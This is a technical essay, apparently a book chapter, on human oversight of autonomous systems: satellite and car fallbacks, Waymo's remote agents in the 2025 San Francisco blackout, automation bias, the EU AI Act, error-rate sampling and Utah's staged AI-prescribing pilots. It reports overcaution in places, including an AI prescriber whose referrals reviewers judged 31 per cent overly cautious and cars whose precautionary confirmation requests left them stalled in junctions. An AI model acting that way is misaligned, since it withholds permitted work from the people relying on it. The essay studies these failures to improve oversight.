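The pull-over was meant to reduce risk, but it relied on the assumption that the car was free to move. The designers of Auto GCAS guarded against this kind of error by ranking "do no harm" above preventing collisions and by forbidding a recovery during aerial refuelling or after certain equipment failures. A similar rule for cars would forbid any movement after a collision until the car had accounted for everyone who had been near it.

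Such a rule is justified even if it leaves many cars in the road, because dragging a person is far worse than blocking a lane. If it is 100,000 times worse, the car should move only if the chance that somebody is underneath is below 1 in 100,000. A car that has just hit something and no longer detects it cannot be that sure. Moving can still be right in a few places where staying is just as dangerous, such as on a railway crossing with a train coming.

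### If the link never returns

Most fallbacks are ways of waiting for an operator, so operators must also decide in advance what the system does if nobody ever answers. The system should try reversible steps before irreversible ones. The table gives a possible sequence for the wildfire satellite. The first two times come from the envelope described earlier, and the others are invented.

| Time since last contact | What the satellite does |
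|---|---|
| 12 hours | Stops sending fire alerts |
| 24 hours | Stops re-pointing its camera and follows its schedule |
| 3 days | Switches to its spare receiver and antenna, then restarts its radio |
| 10 days | Enters safe mode and tries each radio in turn every day |
| 1 year | Shuts down for good, after lowering its orbit if it can do so safely |

The satellite switches to its spare radio because it cannot determine whether the fault is on board or on the ground. Such steps can save a mission even when human error caused the loss of contact. In July 2023 a mistaken command turned the antenna of NASA's Voyager 2 probe two degrees away from Earth. The probe was programmed to reset its orientation several times a year, and the next reset, in October, would probably have reestablished contact. NASA restored contact in August by sending an unusually powerful signal.

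Shutting down for good includes draining the batteries and any remaining fuel, so that they cannot explode and scatter debris. The satellite should wait so long before shutting down because it cannot be recovered afterward. Lowering the orbit is risky because the satellite may cross the paths of others while using an outdated catalogue, with nobody to warn them. If its position estimate is poor, it should shut down where it is.

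A drone that loses its link has only minutes to act. It might hover for 30 seconds in case the link recovers, then fly home. If it cannot reach home, it might land at the nearest site its operators have approved. A car that has stopped safely can wait much longer. It should keep its hazard lights on and stay where it is until a person takes charge, remotely or at the roadside.

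## The human operator at the other end

When a driverless car stops and requests help, an operator must be free to answer, respond soon enough and give the right answer. Engineers can therefore describe the operator by capacity, delay and error rate, as they would any other component. The best public evidence on all three comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, because one evening too many of its cars requested help at once.

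### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that their choice is safe. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests spiked and the agents could not keep up.

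The backlog of confirmation requests built up over hours. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told a city hearing in March 2026 that the cars coped well at first, The Voice of San Francisco reported. By evening the cars were sending more confirmation requests, responses took longer, and cars stood at junctions while they waited. Waymo had kept the service running so that passengers could finish their trips, but suspended it once it became clear that the power company's estimates for restoring supply were too optimistic.

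At least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The surge also slowed the hotline that emergency crews use to get a car moved. City staff called it 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

The published counts differ. SFCTA reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis and at least 63 manual retrievals, but the first figure seems to count stops instead of cars. Waymo's data list 1,593 stoppages, each lasting at least two minutes according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars entered the blackout area, or about two such stops per car. In KQED's *Is Waymo Ready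 for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo counts 62 retrievals by its own crews and tow trucks, plus two by first responders.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, disagreed that a power cut was too unusual to plan for. "California loses power all the time," she said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

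In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggested another possible cause. If software sorts and assigns requests badly, delays can grow well beyond what a shortage of agents would produce. Images from that night showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so agents may have needed to free particular cars first, which is hard if the software treats each car's request separately. Smith was speculating, and Waymo has not published enough to test his suggestion.

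### When every car asks at once

A backlog can form quickly when requests arrive faster than agents can answer them. Waymo has not disclosed how often its cars request help or how long each answer takes, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose 70 agents each take 30 seconds per request, so that together they clear 140 a minute. If 250 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by 110 a minute and reaches 1,100 after ten minutes. A car that requests help at that point will wait about eight minutes (1,100 / 140).

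The same 70 agents would look more than sufficient on an ordinary day. If each of 3,000 cars asks for help once an hour, an average of 50 requests arrive per minute. When cars ask for unrelated reasons, that number typically varies by about seven in either direction (the square root of 50), so it would practically never exceed 140. A manager with enough staff to handle 140 requests a minute, nearly three times the average, could reasonably feel safe.

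This calculation fails in a blackout because the requests have a common cause. Suppose 800 of the 3,000 cars are in the area without power and each sends a request every 3 minutes 45 seconds. Together they send 213 requests a minute. The other 2,200 cars send 37, which brings the total to 250, five times the normal load.

The queue would eventually stop growing, because a car waiting for one answer does not request another. After serving the rest of the fleet, the agents could give the 800 cars about 103 answers a minute, or one per car every 7.8 minutes. If each car drives for 3 minutes 45 seconds after an answer before it needs the next, it waits for the other four minutes. About half of the 800 cars would then be standing still at any moment, many of them in junctions.

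To keep up with 250 requests a minute, the company would need 125 agents, or would have to answer each request in 17 seconds. A better remedy is to answer the shared question once. Jain told the supervisors that Waymo can now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, so cars that reach dark signals don't have to send a request. One wrong message would mislead every car that receives it, so a message to the fleet deserves more checking than an answer to a single car.

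Cars could also take the queue into account themselves, by using the expected wait as the delay in the earlier formula for asking.

In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Cummings says she wants the federal government to require backup capacity for remote operations. Legal scholars quoted by Smart Cities Dive propose that regulators make robotaxi companies take part in emergency simulations. These would be especially useful because regulators and companies can learn almost nothing from ordinary days about how the queue behaves when requests share a cause.

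Fixing how cars respond to dark traffic signals does not prepare a fleet for other events that affect many cars at once. On 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for fireworks, Waymo cars again contributed to gridlock. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) quotes a letter from the mayor, Daniel Lurie, saying that the manual overrides meant for public safety crews reportedly "did not work as designed". Lurie asked the state for a working override and for proof that fleets can handle large incidents.

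### What companies disclose about their operators

In February 2026 Waymo disclosed that it has about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 (*Advice, not control*, 2026). About half work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. The agents respond to requests, and the car can reject their advice. They do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. The median one-way network delay is about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad.

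The disclosures followed questions from Senator Edward Markey to seven companies. His office published the answers, including the delays below, in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

| Company | Usual one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US agents | 150 ms | Not reported |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 ms | Not reported |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not reported |
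| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | Not reported |
| Zoox | Not reported | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Withheld | Withheld |

Markey's office treats these differences as a serious safety concern. They would matter a great deal for remote driving, which the office says can become dangerous at a delay of 300 milliseconds. Tesla lets its operators drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, at which the car travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. The differences matter much less for advice, because if an agent needs 30 seconds to answer, a round trip of half a second adds less than 2 per cent to the wait.

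All seven companies refused to disclose how often their operators step in. Waymo argued in its letter to Markey that the raw number of requests reveals little, because the car resolves the vast majority of them before an agent answers. This is a fair point, but it makes the number of requests that a car cannot resolve alone more important. Suppose cars normally resolve 80 per cent of their requests. If something stops them from resolving any, the agents' workload rises fivefold even though the cars ask no more often.

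Waymo also wrote that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, but long delays on an evening like 20 December may barely change that average. If agents answered a million requests in ten seconds each and another 1,600 in ten minutes each, the average would rise by only about one second. The times for the slowest answers on the worst days would be more informative. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. It had earlier refused to tell the state regulator how many stoppages there were, calling the number a trade secret, and a judge reprimanded it.

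Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, also withheld its request rate. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) wrote that a truck must stay safe even if no specialist ever responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars can also pull over when they lose their connection, but in the blackout many of them waited in traffic lanes. Smith writes that a system that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably shouldn't be classed as able to drive without human backup.

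### A wrong answer at a school bus

On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and state law required traffic in both directions to wait. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigator, describes what followed:

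1. The car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus.
2. The car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. A fourth vehicle passed the bus.
4. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".
5. The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a vehicle behind it followed.

Nobody was hurt. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers, so the car did no worse than the traffic around it. But it had correctly stopped at first, and asking for help led it to pass the bus when it should have stayed where it was.

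Markey's office asked whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Neither a missing licence nor a delay seems a likely explanation. The agent worked in Michigan, and Waymo requires its agents to hold a licence. The bus was stationary with its arms out before and after the answer, so a delay of 150 milliseconds would have made no difference. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

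The office's other doubt, about whether a car would ignore dangerous advice, is stronger. Every company assured the office that a car would, but this one did not. A car can reject a suggested path that would hit a cyclist, because its own sensors detect the cyclist, but it has more difficulty rejecting the answer to a question it sent because its confidence was low.

The car could still combine the answer with its own estimate. Suppose it had put the chance of a bus with active signals at 80 per cent, and agents answer such questions correctly 97 per cent of the time. After a "No", the chance falls to (0.8 × 0.03) / (0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.97), or 11 per cent. "No" is then probably correct, but the remaining risk is far too high to drive past children. If passing a loading bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should stay until the chance is below about 0.1 per cent.

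A second "No" from another agent would lower it to 0.4 per cent if the two made errors independently, which is still too high, and two agents looking at the same blurred image may well make the same mistake. The safer rule for this question is to keep the car where it is if an agent answers "Yes", and not to release it on a single "No" while its own sensors still indicate a bus.

Software faults have also caused Waymo's cars to pass school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed in December 2025, describes cars that stopped for a bus and moved off before it had switched off its lights or retracted its arm. Waymo had already updated the affected cars when it filed the report. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 cars to determine whether the update was adequate, because most of the reported violations came after it. Claims Journal's *US Opens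 Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) does not give the number of violations that involved an agent. Without that number, nobody outside the company can tell whether agents prevent more of these errors than they cause.

Agents can help in other situations. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, an agent in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police, according to the NTSB. The child had minor injuries.

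### Automation bias

The agent in Austin answered an open question, but many operators check an answer that a machine has already proposed. This brings a different kind of error, caused by automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. People may miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or follow a wrong instruction despite contrary evidence.

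Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, and some also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, 59 per cent of the students who had it responded correctly, compared with 97 per cent of those who had only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges showed it was wrong.

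Experience reduces the effect but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The table shows how often they chose the right category.

| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
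| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These results complicate estimating an operator's accuracy from ordinary work. If a machine is right in 90 of 100 cases, an operator who approves everything is also right in 90 and catches no errors. The useful figure is the operator's accuracy on the ten cases the machine got wrong. Airport security staff face the same problem because weapons are rare, and their scanners insert artificial images of weapons into scans of real bags to test whether screeners notice. Operators of edge systems could be given occasional test cases too, provided that no real machine acts on their answers.

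### Takeover times and supervision ratios

People also need time to understand a situation before they can act in it. In a driving simulator, Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers to take back control from an automated car when there was no emergency (*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, 2017). The median takeover time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. Times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

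At 30 metres per second, a car travels 138 metres in the median time and 771 metres in the longest. A designer who allows only for the median leaves half the drivers too little time. A remote operator will probably need longer than these drivers, who were already sitting in the car and facing the road.

The number of machines that one person can supervise depends mainly on how long each runs without help. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), called this number fan-out. If a machine can run alone for a time N and then needs a person's attention for a time I, fan-out is

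(N + I) / I.

A car that runs for an hour and then needs 30 seconds of help has a fan-out of 121. In the blackout illustration, the car ran for only 3 minutes 45 seconds between requests, for a fan-out of 8.5. One agent could comfortably handle 43 cars in the first case but nowhere near that many in the second, although the agent works equally fast in both. A regulator that set a fixed ratio would therefore need to specify the conditions in which it must hold.

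Fan-out also assumes that machines take turns and that people can work without pause. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Guerlain asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. Performance and awareness of the situation fell significantly with 16 missiles. The researchers suggested that performance declines once people are busy more than 70 per cent of the time. By that rule, the 70 agents in the illustration should plan for 98 requests a minute instead of 140.

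The figure of 16 applies to that task and screen, so it does not carry over to cars. The 70 per cent rule may generalise better, but it also comes from short sessions. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, with breaks and a programme for managing fatigue. A limit measured over a short session may be too high near the end of such a shift.

### Oversight in name only

A rule that requires a person to check a machine's decisions may do little good if people often miss its errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green argues that such a rule can do harm. Green examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people for tasks that the evidence suggests people cannot do reliably, such as spotting wrong outputs. The requirement then makes a flawed system seem acceptable, so an agency may adopt one it would otherwise have rejected. The requirement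 also shifts blame from those who chose the system to the person who approved its output.

An operator's check can add more errors than it removes. Suppose a machine is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, and the operator corrects 40 per cent of those errors but also overturns 3 per cent of the right answers. The uncorrected errors are 0.6 × 5 = 3 per cent of all cases, and the new ones are 0.03 × 95 = 2.85 per cent. The total is 5.85 per cent, so the check makes the results slightly worse while appearing to be a safeguard.

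One reply is that people do more than correct errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price list other roles, such as explaining a decision, taking responsibility for it, or slowing down a process that would otherwise move too fast. They want lawmakers to specify the person's role and design the job around it. For example, an agent who is poor at judging school buses is still useful for calling an ambulance.

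One could also accept the evidence but blame the conditions in which people work. Sterz and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that a supervisor needs the power to change the outcome, enough understanding of the system and the situation, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. The agents in San Francisco had the power to release a car, but the queue kept them from using it in time. More capacity would have fixed that delay, but not the error in Austin, where the agent responded with the wrong answer.

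Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that it is suitable for the decision at all and that the proposed form of oversight works. This seems right for edge systems too, and it is practical because the companies that run them already log every request and answer. For each common type of question, such as those about dark signals or school buses, Waymo could compare the errors its agents corrected with those they introduced, then drop the checks that do harm.

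### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law relies heavily on human oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must enable the people in charge to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
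- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

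Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it that year. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the act, such as recruitment and the management of critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Cars and aircraft are regulated products too, but the act leaves them to their own safety laws. The European Commission must take the act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws, so Article 14 will affect a driverless car only indirectly. The act also excludes systems used solely for military purposes.

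The article covers automation bias, which many older policies left out. But making operators aware of the bias is a weak remedy, and a provider could comply by running a training course that has no effect on how they work. The article also sets no limit on how long a request may wait or how many machines one person may supervise. Its requirement that oversight be effective could cover both if regulators ask for measurements instead of a description of the control room.

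California has started to set more specific rules. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces licensing and training standards for remote assistants and a requirement that companies report when their vehicles become immobilised. Companies must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Driverless cars can now get citations*. That limit would have ruled out the 53-minute hold in December, but it covers only the hotline, and there is no such deadline for an agent to answer a car waiting in a junction.

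## Monitoring in service and changing the limits

A company can check its operators' answers because each one follows a logged request. No one checks most decisions that a system makes alone. Operators therefore have to choose which decisions the device records, which records it sends back and how many a person checks. They also need those checks to judge whether the system should have more or less freedom.

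### What to send home

A satellite with a very slow link can send home every score but very few images. Suppose the wildfire satellite stores 32 bytes for each image it classifies, covering the time, place, score, decision, battery charge, monitor's response and model version. At 5,000 images a day, the complete log takes 160 kilobytes. Joukhadar, Ortiz del Castillo and colleagues report in *Flight Demonstration of On-Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT Nanosatellite* that SpIRIT, an Australian research satellite, could send about one megabyte a day, shared among its instruments. A thumbnail image took half a day's allowance, and a full image took six or seven days' worth.

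| Record | How much to send | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and decisions | All | Changes in the input or in how often the satellite defers |
| Overrides by the monitor | All, with the action it blocked | A network that has come to rely on the monitor |
| Near-limit events, such as a 29-degree turn when the limit is 30 | All | A limit that the satellite may soon break, or one that is too tight |
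| Requests and answers | All | Operators' delays and errors |
| Routine cases | A random sample, with images | Errors made with high confidence |

A system that sends only what it detects can look efficient because it misses events. In *What a gated sensing pipeline never looks at*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) tested software that watches a scene from the air and sends a short report when it detects an event of interest. On a flight with four staged events, it reported one and sent about 42,000 times less data than the video contained. On a flight with no staged events, it correctly reported nothing and sent about 156,000 times less data, but a detector that never worked would have sent just as little. After the researchers corrected an error in how the software measured speed, it reported only one of seven staged events across four flights.

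The software kept good records. It sent a regular signal, so operators could tell whether it had nothing to report or the radio had failed, and it logged a reason each time it declined to examine an object closely. On the flight with four events, it made 12 close examinations and declined 1,431. In 57 of the cases it declined, the evidence was already so negative that the software had stopped looking, so an early mistake could go uncorrected.

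### Errors that nobody sees

Venkat and Anjali used these logs to find where the software lost each of the three events it missed. For a dark car at a driveway, the evidence reached 3.19, but a report required 3.81. Operators who received a list of near-threshold cases would have found this miss.

They would not have found a black pickup truck that was parked across a driveway for the whole flight. The software learned what was normal at each spot from the objects it observed there, so the truck's presence made it look normal. The truck scored 0.13 for unusual position, far below the threshold of 0.55. Only a random sample of cases could have revealed it. The software never tracked the third event, a staged handover, so even a random sample of tracked objects would have missed it. The sample has to come from the raw images. The researchers knew about all three misses only because they had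 staged the events.

Driverless cars can have the same blind spot. *A Serverless Edge-Native Data Processing Architecture for Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) describes vehicles that save bandwidth and storage by keeping only the recordings that onboard software classifies as novel, uncertain or critical. This is a good way to collect training data, but it may discard recordings of confident errors in scenes that look familiar.

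A system can make more errors in the cases it decides itself than operators find in the cases it defers. Suppose it handles 10,000 cases a month, defers 1,000 and is wrong on 2 per cent of the other 9,000. Operators who review only the deferred cases will miss all 180 of those errors. If they also check 300 randomly chosen cases from the 9,000, they will find about six errors and can estimate the total.

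Operators can check some kinds of case more heavily than others, as long as they weight the results. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,000 cases scored just above the threshold, and operators check 200 of those and 200 of the other 8,000. They find ten errors in the first group and one in the second. Scaling each sample up to the size of its group gives an estimated 50 + 40 = 90 errors, or 1 per cent. Without weighting, 11 errors in 400 checks would give 2.75 per cent, which is far too high.

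### How many clean cases are enough?

Operators who check n randomly chosen cases and find no errors can be 95 per cent confident that the system's error rate is below about 3/n. If the rate were 3/n, the chance of finding no errors would be (1 − 3/n)ⁿ, which is about 5 per cent when n is large. To show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, operators need to check about 3,000 cases if they find no errors, and more for each error they find.

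| Errors found | Upper limit on the error rate after 3,000 cases | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 4,700 |
| 2 | 0.21% | 6,300 |
| 3 | 0.26% | 7,800 |

A system's true error rate has to be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. At 0.05 per cent, half the limit, a system would get through 3,000 cases without an error only 22 per cent of the time. At 0.01 per cent, it would do so 74 per cent of the time.

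Rare actions may never provide enough cases. The wildfire satellite may send at most two alerts a day, so collecting 3,000 alerts would take more than four years. Its operators cannot show from alerts alone that fewer than one in 1,000 is false, so they should keep the daily cap.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and that the person checking them notices every error. If the satellite photographs the same gas flare on ten passes, the ten images provide little more evidence than one. If the checker notices only 60 per cent of errors, 3,000 cases in which the checker found no errors support a limit of 0.17 per cent instead of 0.10. Operators can measure the share of errors the checker notices by mixing in cases with known errors.

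### Detecting drift

An error rate measured in summer may not hold in winter. Operators can look for such drift in the scores, the share of cases deferred and the outcomes. Scores and deferrals need no correct answers, so software can track them every day. Both can stay steady while the errors multiply, as in this invented example:

| | Summer month | Winter month |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 10,000 | 10,000 |
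| Deferred | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average score of cases decided alone | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Errors in cases decided alone | 180 | 540 |

In summer, the satellite defers a tenth of its images, mostly hazy scenes. In winter there is less haze but more thin cloud, so it still defers a tenth. But low winter sunlight also glints off roofs and solar farms, and the network gives many of these glints a high score for fire, so errors triple among the images that nobody checks.

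Some systems are designed to hold the deferral rate steady. If engineers cap the share of cases that go to people, and the software moves its threshold to keep to that cap, they can't use the rate to judge the quality of the decisions. A change in the rate is still worth investigating, but the cause may be harmless, such as a week of fog that leads to more deferrals.

Errors can be measured directly only from outcomes. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) notes that correct answers are typically unavailable in use, so operators usually have to obtain them by checking a sample. With 300 checks a month and a normal error rate of 2 per cent, they should expect six errors on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.4. An alarm set at 14 errors, a little over three standard deviations above the average, would sound falsely in about one month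 in 300. If the true error rate rose to 6 per cent, the alarm would have an 86 per cent chance of sounding in the first month. With only 50 checks a month, a similar alarm would have about a one-in-three chance.

### Rules for widening and narrowing

A rule for widening autonomy should state how many checked cases it requires, how many errors it allows, what conditions the cases must cover and who approves the change. Narrowing autonomy should require much less evidence. One serious error, too many errors in a month's sample or a gap in the logs could be enough, and software can apply such a rule by itself. Widening needs the stricter rule because widening by mistake does harm until somebody notices, while the satellite loses only a few good images if its autonomy is narrowed unnecessarily.

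The rule must count every case since the stage began. A system with a 1 per cent error rate has a 37 per cent chance of handling 100 cases without an error. Operators who keep running batches of 100 until one has no errors have a 90 per cent chance of succeeding within five batches, even though the system has not improved.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

One of the best-documented examples of staged autonomy comes from medicine. In October 2026 Nolla Health announced that Utah had authorised a pilot in which its AI issues new acne prescriptions to adults, based on a questionnaire and a face scan. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the stages:

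| Stage | Physicians' role | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it | 4 weeks |
| Up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | Not stated |

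To move to the next stage, the company must get the state's written approval and meet safety targets, including 95 per cent agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months and relaxes certain rules without endorsing the product. Any change to the safety protocol must be in writing and signed by all parties. The company's terms of service may not exclude its liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause.

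A hundred patients are enough to reveal a common fault. If the software made a harmful error for one patient in 20, the chance of seeing no such errors in the first stage would be less than 1 per cent. But seeing no serious adverse events in 100 patients shows only that the rate is below about 3 per cent. If the true rate were one in 1,000, there would be a 90 per cent chance of seeing none in the first 100 patients and a 61 per cent chance of seeing none in 500. The agreement target is similarly imprecise, because with 95 agreements in 100, the true agreement rate could be as low as 90 per cent.

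Such small samples are defensible for acne, which the company describes as low-risk and backed by decades of clinical evidence, but they would not be for a drug that can kill one patient in 1,000.

In the last stage, how useful the sample is depends on the number of patients. With 1,000 prescriptions a month, physicians review 100, and there is a 13 per cent chance that the sample will miss a fault affecting 2 per cent of patients that month. With 100 prescriptions, they review ten, and the chance rises to 82 per cent. A minimum number of reviews would be safer than a fixed percentage. Reviewing every side effect helps, but it cannot catch a wrong prescription that fails to work without causing side effects.

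### What counts as agreement

An earlier Utah pilot, in which software from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, shows that the agreement rate depends on how it is counted. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved in 97 per cent of cases. The same software would miss a 95 per cent target like Nolla's with one reviewer but meet it with two.

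The reviewers also checked the cases that the AI referred to them and judged 31 per cent of the referrals overly cautious. For every 100 requests, there were about nine overly cautious referrals and six or seven renewals that the first physician questioned. An audit of only one group would have supported changing the limits in only one direction. However, the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has begun an independent review.

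Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians check the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. These numbers are larger than Nolla's, but the pilot covers 191 drugs, so the first stage provides only one or two patients per drug on average. Even if physicians found no errors in that stage, this would be almost no evidence about any particular drug.

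The state can narrow this pilot as well as widen it. In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend it immediately. The state refused because a physician still had to approve every renewal, but said it could modify or cancel the programme if it missed its safety benchmarks, according to News From The States. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page listed no serious safety incidents and rated the reported disagreements between the AI and clinicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst.

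The consumer group Public Citizen objects to staged designs in general, warning in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". This is true of the last stage, but continuous review is prone to automation bias. Physicians could find more errors by carefully examining a well-chosen sample, without first seeing the AI's answer, than by looking quickly at every case.

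### What clinicians would accept

*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians who prescribe drugs. Of these, 67.4 per cent said they would not permit AI agents to prescribe unless the system stops and refers a case to a clinician when its calibrated confidence falls below a threshold.

The clinicians also rated the safety of two systems relative to one that never refers cases, on a five-point scale from "much worse" to "much better". The system with calibrated confidence averaged 3.71, and the one with uncalibrated confidence averaged 2.06. The clinicians apparently considered a badly calibrated check worse than none, perhaps because it would give false reassurance.

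Most of the clinicians would not support autonomous AI prescribing even with a calibrated check. No more than 5 per cent favoured letting AI issue new prescriptions without a clinician's approval, even for low-risk drugs, which is what Nolla's second stage allows. Support was highest, at 23.5 per cent, for renewing low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions. The clinicians disagreed on who should set the threshold, but only 5.3 per cent chose AI companies.

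Their preferences also depended on why the AI was uncertain. When several treatments were reasonable, 71 per cent wanted a list of the options and 15 per cent wanted no recommendation. When the AI had data on too few similar patients, 47 per cent wanted no recommendation. Withholding a recommendation in that case would reduce automation bias where the AI's suggestion is least reliable.

Most respondents came from one university hospital system, and the survey measured opinions rather than patients' outcomes. It is good evidence that clinicians want calibrated referral, but it does not show that such referral makes prescribing safe.

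### When the model changes

Updating a model can make the evidence of its reliability obsolete. If a system has decided 3,000 checked cases without an error and engineers then retrain its model, those cases are evidence only about the old model. A confidence score of 0.92 may also correspond to a different error rate after retraining, so the old threshold may let through more errors. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, replacement models typically sent people fewer cases that the model had already got right, but also let more errors through without review. An operator who saw only the drop in requests might have mistaken it for an improvement.

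The checked images are still useful because their correct labels have not changed. If engineers did not use these images for training, they can run the new model on them before it takes control. They can then recalibrate the scores, set new thresholds and return the model to an earlier stage of autonomy until new cases confirm the result.

SpIRIT's team carried out an update in orbit under much tighter constraints. Its cloud detector had learned from 76,800 image tiles taken by other satellites, and it performed badly on SpIRIT's own pictures. The link was too slow to send many images down, so the team did most of the work without them:

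1. The satellite classified 128 images and sent down the logits, times and places.
2. The team looked up the cloud cover at each place and time in a weather database, and labelled an image "cloudy" if average cover was above 20 per cent. Where cover varied too much across the area, a person labelled a thumbnail instead. This happened for 27 images.
3. The team chose the ten images on which the model and the weather data disagreed most, and sent up only their labels.
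4. The satellite retrained the last layer of its network on those ten images.
5. The team compared the old and new models on 20 other images.

Both models were tested on the same images, so a change of scenery could not explain the result. The old model was right on two of the 20 and the new one on 19. Recalibrating the old model without retraining it would have raised its score to eight.

The gain is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The old model was right on 42 per cent of all 128 images, so the 20 were unusually hard for it. Seventeen of the 20 were cloudy, so a model that always answered "cloudy" would have got 17 right. One error in 20 is also compatible with a true error rate of up to 22 per cent. It is also puzzling that the model's "cloudy" answers rose from three to 18, because all ten training images were clear, which would normally make a model less likely to answer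 "cloudy". Joukhadar and colleagues do not explain this.

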